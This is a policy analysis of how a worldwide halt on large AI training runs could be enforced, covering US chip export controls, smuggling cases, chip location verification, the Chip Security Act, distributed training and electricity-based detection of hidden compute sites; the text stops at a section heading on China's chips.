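After the first controls in October 2022, the US government repeatedly tightened the technical limits. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. Chip companies and partner countries protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

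Policy towards China then loosened. In December 2025 the administration announced that it would approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful AI chip than any it had previously allowed there (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). Since January 2026, officials have considered exports of such chips to China case by case. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they still presume refusal when a chip would reach China from a third country, or when the buyer is an overseas subsidiary of a Chinese company.

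In late February 2026, the Commerce Department circulated a draft replacement for the Diffusion Rule that would have given it power over nearly all exports of advanced American AI chips, including to allies. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* describes three levels of control. Shipments of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300s would have gone through a simplified review. Buyers of larger quantities would have needed clearance before applying for a licence, and might have had to accept inspections. Once a company had 200,000 GB300s in one country, that country's government would have had to negotiate with Washington and commit to investment in American AI infrastructure.

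The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official quoted in Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* said it "was always a draft and remains a draft". The United States had prepared two worldwide licensing systems in fourteen months and put neither into practice. A halt would need a much stricter system, since a thousand GB300s equal about 2,500 H100s, more than 150 times the largest cluster the MIRI draft would leave unsupervised.

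### Renting chips abroad

Controls on shipments did not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in another country and using them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, addressed this in November 2026, with the stated aim of preventing companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

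The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined Total Processing Performance above 12 million, equivalent to about 758 H100s, in a single data centre or several that work as one.

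It also covers chips that a data centre bought for other customers and later offers to Chinese ones. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face restrictions on future purchases.

At half speed, 758 H100s would take 42 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP but only about 15 days to perform 10²⁴. The threshold would therefore hinder a Chinese company trying to train a very large model, but it would be far too high to enforce the MIRI draft's cap. A customer might also stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected operators.

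The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the government fears that traders in those countries will pass chips on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, but exporters must report sales to them. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

A week before the rule took effect, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving computing capacity abroad before any new restriction, and that smaller laboratories were considering it. Chip owners would have an even stronger reason to move or hide their chips before a worldwide halt.

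### How many chips smugglers have moved

Estimates of the number of chips that reached China illegally differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, according to Quartz. MIRI cites a range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s. Epoch AI is 90 per cent confident that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000.

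The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The CNAS figure covers one year, while Epoch AI's covers all smuggling up to the end of 2025. CNAS also counted chips, while Epoch AI counted computing power, so one smuggled B200 adds about 2.3 to Epoch AI's total.

CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. When sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 GPUs and listings for separate cards about 400. That works out to around 100,000 H100s in total in December 2024, but CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers could exaggerate their stock, and several could advertise the same chips.

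Epoch AI started its estimate from indictments and investigative journalism, which together point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents. That figure is close to the bottom of Epoch's range. The rest of the range allows for undetected smuggling, so it is more speculative.

Trade statistics can help detect smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, although trade records can disagree for innocent reasons. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, the *Financial Times* found evidence in contracts and company documents that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the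 United States restricted the H20 in April 2025.

If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power but only 3 per cent of the world's. The export controls therefore failed to keep out large numbers of chips, though they did restrict China's supply, since a country that could buy chips freely would hardly have relied on smugglers for a third of its computing power.

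### Front companies and replica servers

American prosecutors have charged eleven people in four major cases since November 2025 (Dennis 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). The table gives the prosecutors' account. Its values are not strictly comparable, because some are for hardware and the Tampa figure is for payments.

| Case | What prosecutors say happened | Value |
|---|---|---|
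| Janford Realtor, Tampa | A supposed estate agency sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents stopped a further 50 H200s. | $3.9 million |
| Hao Global, near Houston | A shell company bought H100s and H200s and shipped them under labels such as "adapter modules". | $160 million |
| Supermicro | A company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion of servers and forwarded some of them to China. | $510 million |
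| Earthmade Computer, California | A reseller sent servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and on to China. | $300 million |

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a Chinese executive to the Supermicro case. They allege that he used his own companies to hide orders for Chinese customers and for Megaspeed, a Singapore company. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reported that he allegedly worked on Megaspeed's behalf. The indictment also alleges that the group showed American inspectors replica servers after the real ones had left for China, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

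Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, had already described this method to a House of Representatives committee in 2025. He said smugglers who learned of a coming inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had sent to China and attached them to other machines. An inspection based on labels would miss this. Large numbers of machines also make inspection harder. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers, which would hold nearly 17,000 chips at eight per server.

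The four cases in the table involve about $974 million. At the chip prices used earlier to estimate compensation, Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents would be worth between $9 billion and $26 billion. This suggests that prosecutors have brought charges over roughly 4 to 11 per cent of the trade by value. Some of the charges concern attempted exports or shipments made in 2026, so the share for the period up to 2025 may be lower.

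A smuggler faces up to 20 years in prison. But under the deterrence model that Parshall cites, if the chance of being caught is 10 per cent, smuggling is still worthwhile for anyone whose gain exceeds a ninth of the penalty.

In the 2024 budget year, BIS had about $191 million and fewer than 600 staff for all American controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, not just AI chips. A halt might need many times that number of people just to inspect the largest declared data centres.

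Other governments could help with enforcement, and Taiwan matters most because so many chips and servers come from there. In June 2026 Taiwan was considering a ban on AI chip exports to all of China, with criminal penalties (James, 2026, *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China*). The measures would extend beyond blacklisted companies and let Taiwanese prosecutors treat the diversion of servers as a crime, so prosecutors could act against local manufacturers and traders without relying on an American case.

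### What a 1 per cent leak would mean

If 1 per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents escaped supervision, those 200,000 would be enough for twenty sites of 10,000 each. Each site could exceed the MIRI draft's cap in little more than a day. A government that gathered all 200,000 in one cluster could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 58 days.

A leak of that size would be smaller than Epoch AI's estimate for China of 1.4 to 8 per cent of the world's stock. To keep the number of unsupervised chips below 10,000, governments would have to supervise 99.95 per cent of the stock, and 10,000 chips would still be enough for 625 clusters of 16.

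The Chinese figures are an imperfect guide to smuggling during a halt. Under export controls, a front company can buy chips openly in dozens of countries and only has to hide where they go next. A worldwide register would remove those open markets, so smugglers would have to steal chips, bribe officials or falsify factory records. But export controls have mainly had to stop buyers in a few countries. During a halt, any government or company that wanted a forbidden model might buy smuggled chips, and a shortage would make it willing to pay more.

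Chips that evade tracking would probably also be scattered among many owners. If a smuggler sold 200 chips to each of a thousand buyers, no site would have 10,000 chips, but each buyer could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two months.

### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Location verification would let a manufacturer or regulator notice when a chip had left its approved site. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

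greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a server receives the chip's reply 0.8 milliseconds after sending its request, the chip is at most 80 kilometres (50 miles) away, because the signal has to travel both ways. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the proposed American law, gives roughly this figure for the method's accuracy. If someone moved the chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, a reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 25 milliseconds.

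An owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up beyond this limit, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow one may only mean that the network is busy. Repeating the test and using several servers makes a false alarm less likely. A careful regulator would also allow for radio links, in which signals travel about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The same 0.8-millisecond reply would then show only that the chip is within 120 kilometres of the server.

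Location checks accurate to within 50 miles are enough to detect most smuggling from Southeast Asia to China. But a circle with that radius covers about 20,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Wales, so a company could move its chips from a supervised data centre to a warehouse across town and still pass the check. A halt would therefore also need cameras, seals and inspectors to keep chips in the right building.

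The test also depends on the chip's key staying secret. If a smuggler extracted it, an ordinary computer at the approved site could answer in the chip's place. A disconnected chip gives no answer, whether it is broken, in storage or in another country, so the regulator would have to treat a long period without answers as a reason for a visit.

Signed replies could help inspectors detect replica servers. Inspectors could ask each server to sign a new random number in front of them. A replica without the original chip's key cannot do this, even if its false label carries the right serial number.

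### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require checks like these for exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the commerce secretary up to a year to require a security mechanism on every covered chip sent to or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism could use signal delay to verify a chip's location, or it could be periodic on-site inspections.

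Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that periodic inspections give owners time to move incriminating equipment, and argues for inspections at random or at very short notice. The allegations about replica servers support this criticism.

In December 2026 the act was close to becoming law. It was part of the annual defence bill, along with two other chip bills, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one the measures needed.

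The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. It includes language from the Chip Security Act, according to *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require licences for remote access, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The House had not yet voted on the text but could do so within days.

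Nvidia has campaigned against hidden controls with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund replies that the act requires none of these. The location software would report only roughly where a chip was, not what it was computing, and the chip would keep working at full speed even after someone moved it. The act states that it does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation.

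This answers much of Nvidia's objection, but it also means the act would do less to support a halt than its name suggests. A government could learn that a chip had disappeared but could not use the required mechanism to switch it off.

Other critics worry about privacy and new security flaws. Some compare the act to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the American government to read messages. CAIS Action Fund points out that Nvidia's customers already monitor the temperature and power use of each GPU, which can reveal more about their work than a location accurate to within 50 miles. Under the act, companies would keep the location data and tell the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

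The group also argues that a software update could add the feature, using security functions already in the chips. That would make it quick to introduce, and owners could perhaps add it to existing chips. But smugglers have a strong motive to block or alter such software, and nobody has tested it against them on a large scale.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has also questioned whether the technology works, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, said the company's representatives had reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing,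 and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based verification "technically feasible to develop" and says prototypes already run on H100s.

Industry groups also object that tracking would make American chips less attractive to foreign buyers, and that data centres cut off from the internet could not comply. Supporters answer that tracking would let the United States sell more freely to countries it now regards as smuggling risks. Isolated sites could comply through inspections or certificates from an American company that controls the chips. The supporters' argument about sales is plausible for governments that want American approval, but a buyer with something to hide would still prefer an untracked chip from another supplier.

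Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. This would come much closer to what a halt requires, because officials could refuse the licence instead of only learning that the chip had moved. It would also revive the objection to kill switches that the Chip Security Act was written to avoid.

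## Training spread over many small sites

Chips that escape tracking would probably end up in many small groups, each too slow to complete a forbidden run alone. But these groups could work together through distributed training, in which several sites joined by ordinary or long-distance links carry out one run. Every site could then stay below the limit on cluster size while the run went far above the training cap. The MIRI draft forbids this, but MIRI accepts that the ban may be hard to enforce, since the owner of a small site could deny that it was part of a larger run.

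### How distant sites train one model

In an ordinary data centre, groups of chips hold identical copies of a model and process different parts of the data. After every step they combine their corrections, which keeps the copies identical. Over the internet, the time this takes is roughly

time per update = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ link speed.

The factor of two covers sending and receiving. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies the formula to DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Each update would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

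Low-communication methods avoid most of these exchanges. The best known is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps on its own share of the data. It then sends the others only the difference between its new parameters and the old ones. In the simplest version, the sites average these differences and start the next round from the result:

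new model = old model + average of the sites' changes.

Sites that exchange changes once every 500 steps, instead of every step, need only a 500th of the link speed. DiLoCo's inventors found that this reduced performance only slightly. Sites can also compress their messages by sending only the largest changes, in rough form, and saving the rest for later rounds. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) made their messages more than 146 times smaller this way.

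Another approach divides the model itself. Each site holds some of the network's layers and passes its intermediate results to the next site. No site needs enough memory for the whole model, but the sites have to communicate constantly.

Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute because much of the work is generating text. In a run called INTELLECT-2, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating text did four times as much computation as those adjusting the parameters.

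### What it costs

Sites now lose little time to communication. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier Prime Intellect run, sites trained for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging changes to the model, or 16 per cent of the time. For Covenant-72B, the share was 5.5 per cent.

Averaging the sites' changes to the model causes a larger loss of efficiency. Copies of the model trained on different data diverge, so averaging their changes improves the model less than doing the same work in one place. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight had the same effect as doing a third less training. If the trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

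Memory is the other constraint. When every site holds a full copy of the model, the model must fit in the memory of the smallest site. A developer with thousands of small sites could keep training a small model on more data, but the gains would shrink, and training a larger model with the same computation would give better results.

### The largest runs so far

In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B as the largest training run yet by collaborators working over the internet. The best-documented run since then is Pluralis-8B, which Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues completed in June and described in *Agora* (2026). The table compares both runs with INTELLECT-1 and xAI's Grok 4. The higher estimate for Grok 4 is from Epoch AI.

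| Model | Parameters | Training computation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Up to 112 H100s at 14 sites |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | About 20 participants, each with eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP | About 60 outside machines at a time, plus the company's own |
| Grok 4 | unpublished | 2–5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | xAI's own data centre |

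Training Covenant-72B took 400 to 1,000 times less computation than training Grok 4, and the largest runs of 2026 have probably widened the gap. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on a common test of general knowledge, slightly more than the 65.6 per cent scored by Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on almost twice as much text. Clark (2026) thought in *ImportAI 449* that the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a little old-fashioned by 2026.

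Covenant-72B took about half the computation allowed under the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Each participant's eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, just above the limit for an unsupervised cluster. The participants didn't need to know or trust one another. A blockchain-based system checked each contribution and paid for useful work, and people could join or leave at any time. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports more than 70 participants in all and describes plans for a far larger model.

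### Companies with several data centres

Large companies also spread training over several sites, which poses a different problem for a regulator. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could link 23 data centres in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with spare capacity. The data centres would together draw 10 gigawatts and could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days.

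These data centres would exchange corrections after every step, as chips in one building do, so the model would lose no quality. They would need 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the buildings, and expects splitting the run across sites to lengthen it by no more than five days. Companies still prefer single campuses, which are simpler to run and need fewer permits. They use several sites mainly when they can't get enough electricity in one place.

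Spreading a run over the 23 sites would not help a company hide it. The smallest site would draw 300 megawatts, thirty times the size at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre, and laying the fibre to connect the sites would need permits in many states. A cap on the whole run, or a rule that counts linked sites as one cluster, would cover such a network.

### How far volunteers could go

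Networks that use the ordinary internet are much smaller but have grown faster. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs on these networks had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier training. If both trends continued from the end of 2025, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI considers a run of frontier size technically feasible but, based on how much computing power earlier projects attracted, doubts that these networks can gather enough chips this decade. The largest volunteer project, Folding@home, simulated proteins on its members' computers and peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that speed, 100 days of training would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4. The Bitcoin network, whose members expect to make money, has about $30 billion of equipment. The same sum spent on AI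 could pay for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these two cases, Epoch AI estimates that today's networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, enough for three to six more years of rapid growth.

The forecast is reassuring only if the training cap is high. A network would need Bitcoin-like investment to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, but Covenant-72B already used about half the compute that the MIRI draft would allow. At twentyfold annual growth, the next record would pass that cap within three months and reach 10²⁵ FLOP within a year. Growth is not that regular, as Pluralis-8B was much smaller than Covenant-72B, but a halt with a low cap could not rely on volunteers staying below it.

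Governments could easily find the projects that exist today, because they recruit in public. Pluralis, for example, published its training progress and the locations of its machines on a website. A secret network couldn't advertise for members, so its operator would have to buy the chips or recruit owners privately. However, banning the projects would not remove their methods, which are public.

### What gaming GPUs add

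Pluralis-8B is the best evidence on gaming GPUs, because its developers excluded almost all data-centre chips. Over 40 days, 330 outside machines took part, and 55 per cent of them had an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 gaming card. Most of the others had professional workstation cards. Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven parts, so that no machine had to hold all of it. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63 per cent as much text as a cluster of H100s in one place.

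The run depended less on home computers than these figures suggest. Only Pluralis's own machines could run the first and last parts of the model, and they also did some of the work in between. The median outside machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, many times what a gaming PC has, so many of the cards were probably in professional servers.

The network was also slow. Sixteen H100s, the most the MIRI draft would leave unsupervised, could have done the same amount of computation in about 22 days at half their top speed. At the network's average rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about three and a half years, and one of 10²⁷ more than 3,500. Many more people could have taken part, but Pluralis limited the network to about 60 outside machines at a time, and only 208 of the 612 computers that tried to join got in. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak would need five days for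 10²⁴ FLOP and 13 years for 10²⁷.

Gaming GPUs therefore make a low cap harder to enforce but hardly affect a high one. A single RTX 5090 draws at most about half as much power as an average American household, so electricity records would not reveal it. A network of gamers would more likely be exposed by one of its members, because thousands of people would have to keep it secret.

### A developer who sets out to evade the limit

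A well-funded developer trying to hide is a more serious case than a volunteer project. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, by Robi Rahman of MIRI, examines this case. It assumes that no site has more than 16 H100-equivalents, that the sites communicate over home-grade 100-megabit-per-second connections, and that the authorities are looking for them.

Rahman allows the developer two years. A training run is worth continuing only until a later one, with better chips, better methods and more money, would overtake it. The longest worthwhile run is therefore

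T = 1 ÷ (growth of hardware efficiency + growth of software efficiency + growth of spending).

At today's growth rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman expects a halt to slow growth enough to raise T to about two years. A successful halt would therefore give a violator more time to use a small number of chips.

Rahman's simulator adds up the computation at all sites, then reduces the total to account for losses from infrequent exchanges, compression and averaging. It reduces the total further if the model is too small for the amount of training. The result is the computation that a single, well-planned data centre would need to train an equally good model.

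Rahman found that a developer could exceed the MIRI draft's cap with $1.6 million of hardware. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would cost $31 million, about three times as much as doing it in one place. Reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $3.8 billion. Many companies and some individuals could afford $1.6 million, but very few organisations could spend $3.8 billion secretly.

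The study's conclusion that such models could be "as capable as current frontier models" is hard to reconcile with its own figures. After the reductions, the $3.8 billion network would produce a model equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of well-planned training, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Rahman considers the quality adjustment too large for developers who train a small model for longer so that it is cheaper to run. But his objection applies to moderate overtraining, and this model would receive about fifty times the ideal amount of data for its size.

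The results for large networks are also uncertain. Rahman based the efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated them to up to 250 times more copies. The study also assumes that the developer has enough fresh training data. But Covenant-72B performed better than several of the simulator's original assumptions, and methods are still improving. The finding for the MIRI draft's cap is the most secure, because it needs very few sites and only about twice the computation Lidin and colleagues have already carried out.

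### Countermeasures and the memory limit

Rahman rated six possible countermeasures.

| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower internet connections | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip register with location verification | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
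| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Limit on memory per cluster | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

Monitoring internet traffic would achieve little, because encryption hides the content and each site would send no more data than an ordinary household connection can carry. A chip register works better because distributed training wastes computation, so a violator needs more chips than they would in a single data centre and has to keep more of them off the register. Whistleblowing also becomes more effective as the number of sites grows, since each site needs people to install and maintain it. Rahman suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty.

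This research led directly to the memory limit that MIRI added to its draft in April 2026. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so under the original limit on speed alone, a permitted site could have held more than three times as much memory as 16 H100s, and therefore a much larger model.

According to Rahman, the memory limit reduces the largest model that fits on one site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The developer must accept a worse model or divide a larger one between sites, which takes about five times as many sites for the same quality. Rahman estimates that the limit raises the cost of a secret 10²⁵ FLOP run by about 50 per cent, although MIRI wrote in an earlier summary that it "nearly doubles" the cost of frontier-scale evasion. The extra sites matter more than either increase because they give inspectors and informants more chances to discover the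 run.

MIRI's new definition should make clear whether its memory limit covers gaming cards. The definition limits "accelerator memory", which would include the memory on gaming cards, but MIRI's explanation, like Rahman's paper, refers to high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards do not have. If only high-bandwidth memory counts, the limit would not restrict gaming cards.

### Looking for small sites in electricity data

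In November 2026 Parshall examined whether electricity companies could find sites of this size. A site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as about 20 American households. Parshall concludes that nobody could run one unnoticed on a home's electricity meter, so a hidden site would have to be among commercial and industrial customers.

A site with its own meter would stand out because its load is high and steady, like that of larger clusters. Investigators could also look further up the network, at the roughly 200,000 local lines that leave American substations. Each line has three wires, and switching on a 16-chip site adds about 1 per cent to the peak load on one of them. At a substation meter with a load of about one megawatt, ordinary daytime changes hid an increase of that size, but at night it was seven to eight times the background variation.

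Comparing meters at different levels, as BC Hydro did to find stolen power, makes the signal clearer. In data from the Caltech campus, switching on a 16-chip site would have caused a jump five to seven times as large as the background variation, even during the day.

A site hidden behind the meter of a larger business is harder to find. Using the same factor of five as for larger clusters, Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American premises could conceal 16 chips. Inspectors would then have to visit premises at random, but they need to find only one site to discover the network. With *N* possible hosts and *k* hidden sites, the number of visits needed for a 95 per cent chance is approximately

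visits = *N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)).

The table gives Parshall's results for finding a network of 16-chip sites within two years.

| Size of the run | Sites without a memory limit | Inspections a year | Sites with the memory limit | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 15 | 21,209 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 298 | 1,172 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 33,838 | 10 |

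Large runs are the easiest to catch. The memory limit makes little difference at 10²⁵ FLOP, but at 10²⁷ it forces the developer to use about 26 times as many sites, which together hold more than half a million H100s. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost about $16 billion.

Parshall does not calculate how many inspections the MIRI draft's cap would require, which is where the method is weakest. If a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needed only two sites, the formula gives about 91,000 inspections a year, three times as many as the US workplace-safety agency carries out. Random visits would be a poor way to enforce that cap, so governments would depend on chip registers and informants instead.

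Like Parshall's figures for larger clusters, these assume perfect inspections, honest measurements and power from the grid. If the developer could choose hosts much larger than necessary, finding a 10²⁵ FLOP run would take about 40,000 inspections a year. The Caltech measurements came from accurate billing meters, and Parshall found no public data from the cruder instruments on most local lines. Parshall says AI wrote the appendices and most of the footnotes, which contain much of the technical detail. The study shows the approach is promising in a cooperative country, but no electricity company has tested it on hidden AI chips.

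### Do compute thresholds still make sense?

Dean Ball, a policy writer, already thought that thresholds based on computation would fail when he published *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* in Hyperdimensional, soon after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. In his view, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies as computing gets cheaper, but raising it lets through models that reach the same ability with less computation.

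Distributed training offers a way around rules that apply only above a certain number of chips. Ball's example was a proposal to make cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent enough chips to train a large model. Customers who knew the threshold could avoid the check by keeping each rental below it. Ball expected distributed training to improve, because large companies, start-ups, universities and Chinese developers would all benefit from it, and feared that strict controls would push AI development underground, as bans on drugs did with the drug trade.

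Ball admitted that large-scale distributed training might never work, and listed open questions such as whether it could combine data centres with different owners or different kinds of chips. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B have since shown that both are possible, though far below frontier scale.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the control of computing power, consider fears about decentralized training overstated. They told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres for a frontier run, even when all of a company's sites are counted together. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips went. Cloud companies could also share information about their customers, which would expose anyone who split a run among several of them.

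Heim and Pilz answer Ball's objection well for frontier runs, including his example of the cloud customer. Their answer also suggests that a regulator should add up all the chips a person or company controls instead of judging each site separately. But they rely on the size and expense of frontier training. A run just above 10²⁴ FLOP needs neither a dozen data centres nor special fibre, so Ball's objection to a cap that low remains strong unless governments can account for nearly every chip.

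Reinforcement learning could make larger runs harder to detect too. Transformer notes that companies relying on it might have less need for the large buildings and fibre projects that make frontier training visible. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that this kind of training was still poorly understood.

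## Enforcing the measure across borders

A network of small sites can span several countries, and a company facing a cap at home could move its training to a country without one. The value of a halt therefore depends on which countries take part, how well they can check on one another, and what they do about those that refuse.

### Four possible memberships

The table compares four memberships by their share of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, using Epoch AI's ownership estimates. The American share includes only the five largest owners, so the true figure is higher, though these companies keep some of their chips abroad. The Chinese share includes Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. The third row assumes that the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands act together without China.

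| Members | AI computing covered | Who could continue | Time to match the leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | At least 71% | China, and anyone else with enough chips | Three to six months |
| United States and China | About 80% | Companies in Europe, the Gulf and elsewhere | Perhaps two years |
| Supply-chain countries without China | At least 71% of existing chips, and 96% of the combined 2026 output of Nvidia and Huawei | China, using its present stock and Huawei's chips | Three to six months, but longer to pass them |
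| Nearly every country | Nearly all declared chips | A few holdouts and secret projects | Unknown |

The two-year figure comes from Scher and colleagues, who expect the next closest developer to need "a couple of years" if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere. They think these two countries could get nearly all the others to join, because most states with many chips depend on trade with one or both.

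A joint halt by two governments would still leave up to 4 million H100-equivalents with other owners. Running at half speed, 100,000 of them could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in four months. The two governments could therefore start a halt on their own, but they would soon need the cooperation of the countries where the remaining chips are.

### If the United States stopped alone

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, which now looks slightly too long. As of December 2026, the best downloadable model is the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Sebastian Raschka placed about three months behind the best commercial models. The real gap is probably longer than that, because Raschka compared only publicly available models and American laboratories also have stronger unreleased ones.

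Catching up is also easier than going further. If the Americans stopped, Chinese companies would soon run out of things to imitate and would have to make new advances with far fewer chips.

Some people conclude that the United States could pause only its hardware growth without soon losing its lead in chips over China. American companies would stop adding chips but keep training on those they have. The five largest owners held 14.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with about 1.8 million in China. If China's only new supply came from Huawei, at its 2026 rate of about 880,000 H100-equivalents a year, closing that gap would take about 14 years.

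This argument works only if the United States also stops exports. Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If American customers stopped buying while the factories kept running, the same gap would equal less than seven months of Nvidia's output. More importantly, a hardware pause preserves the American lead by letting American training continue, so it would do little to reassure anyone who thinks existing chips are enough to build a dangerous model.

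### China's chips

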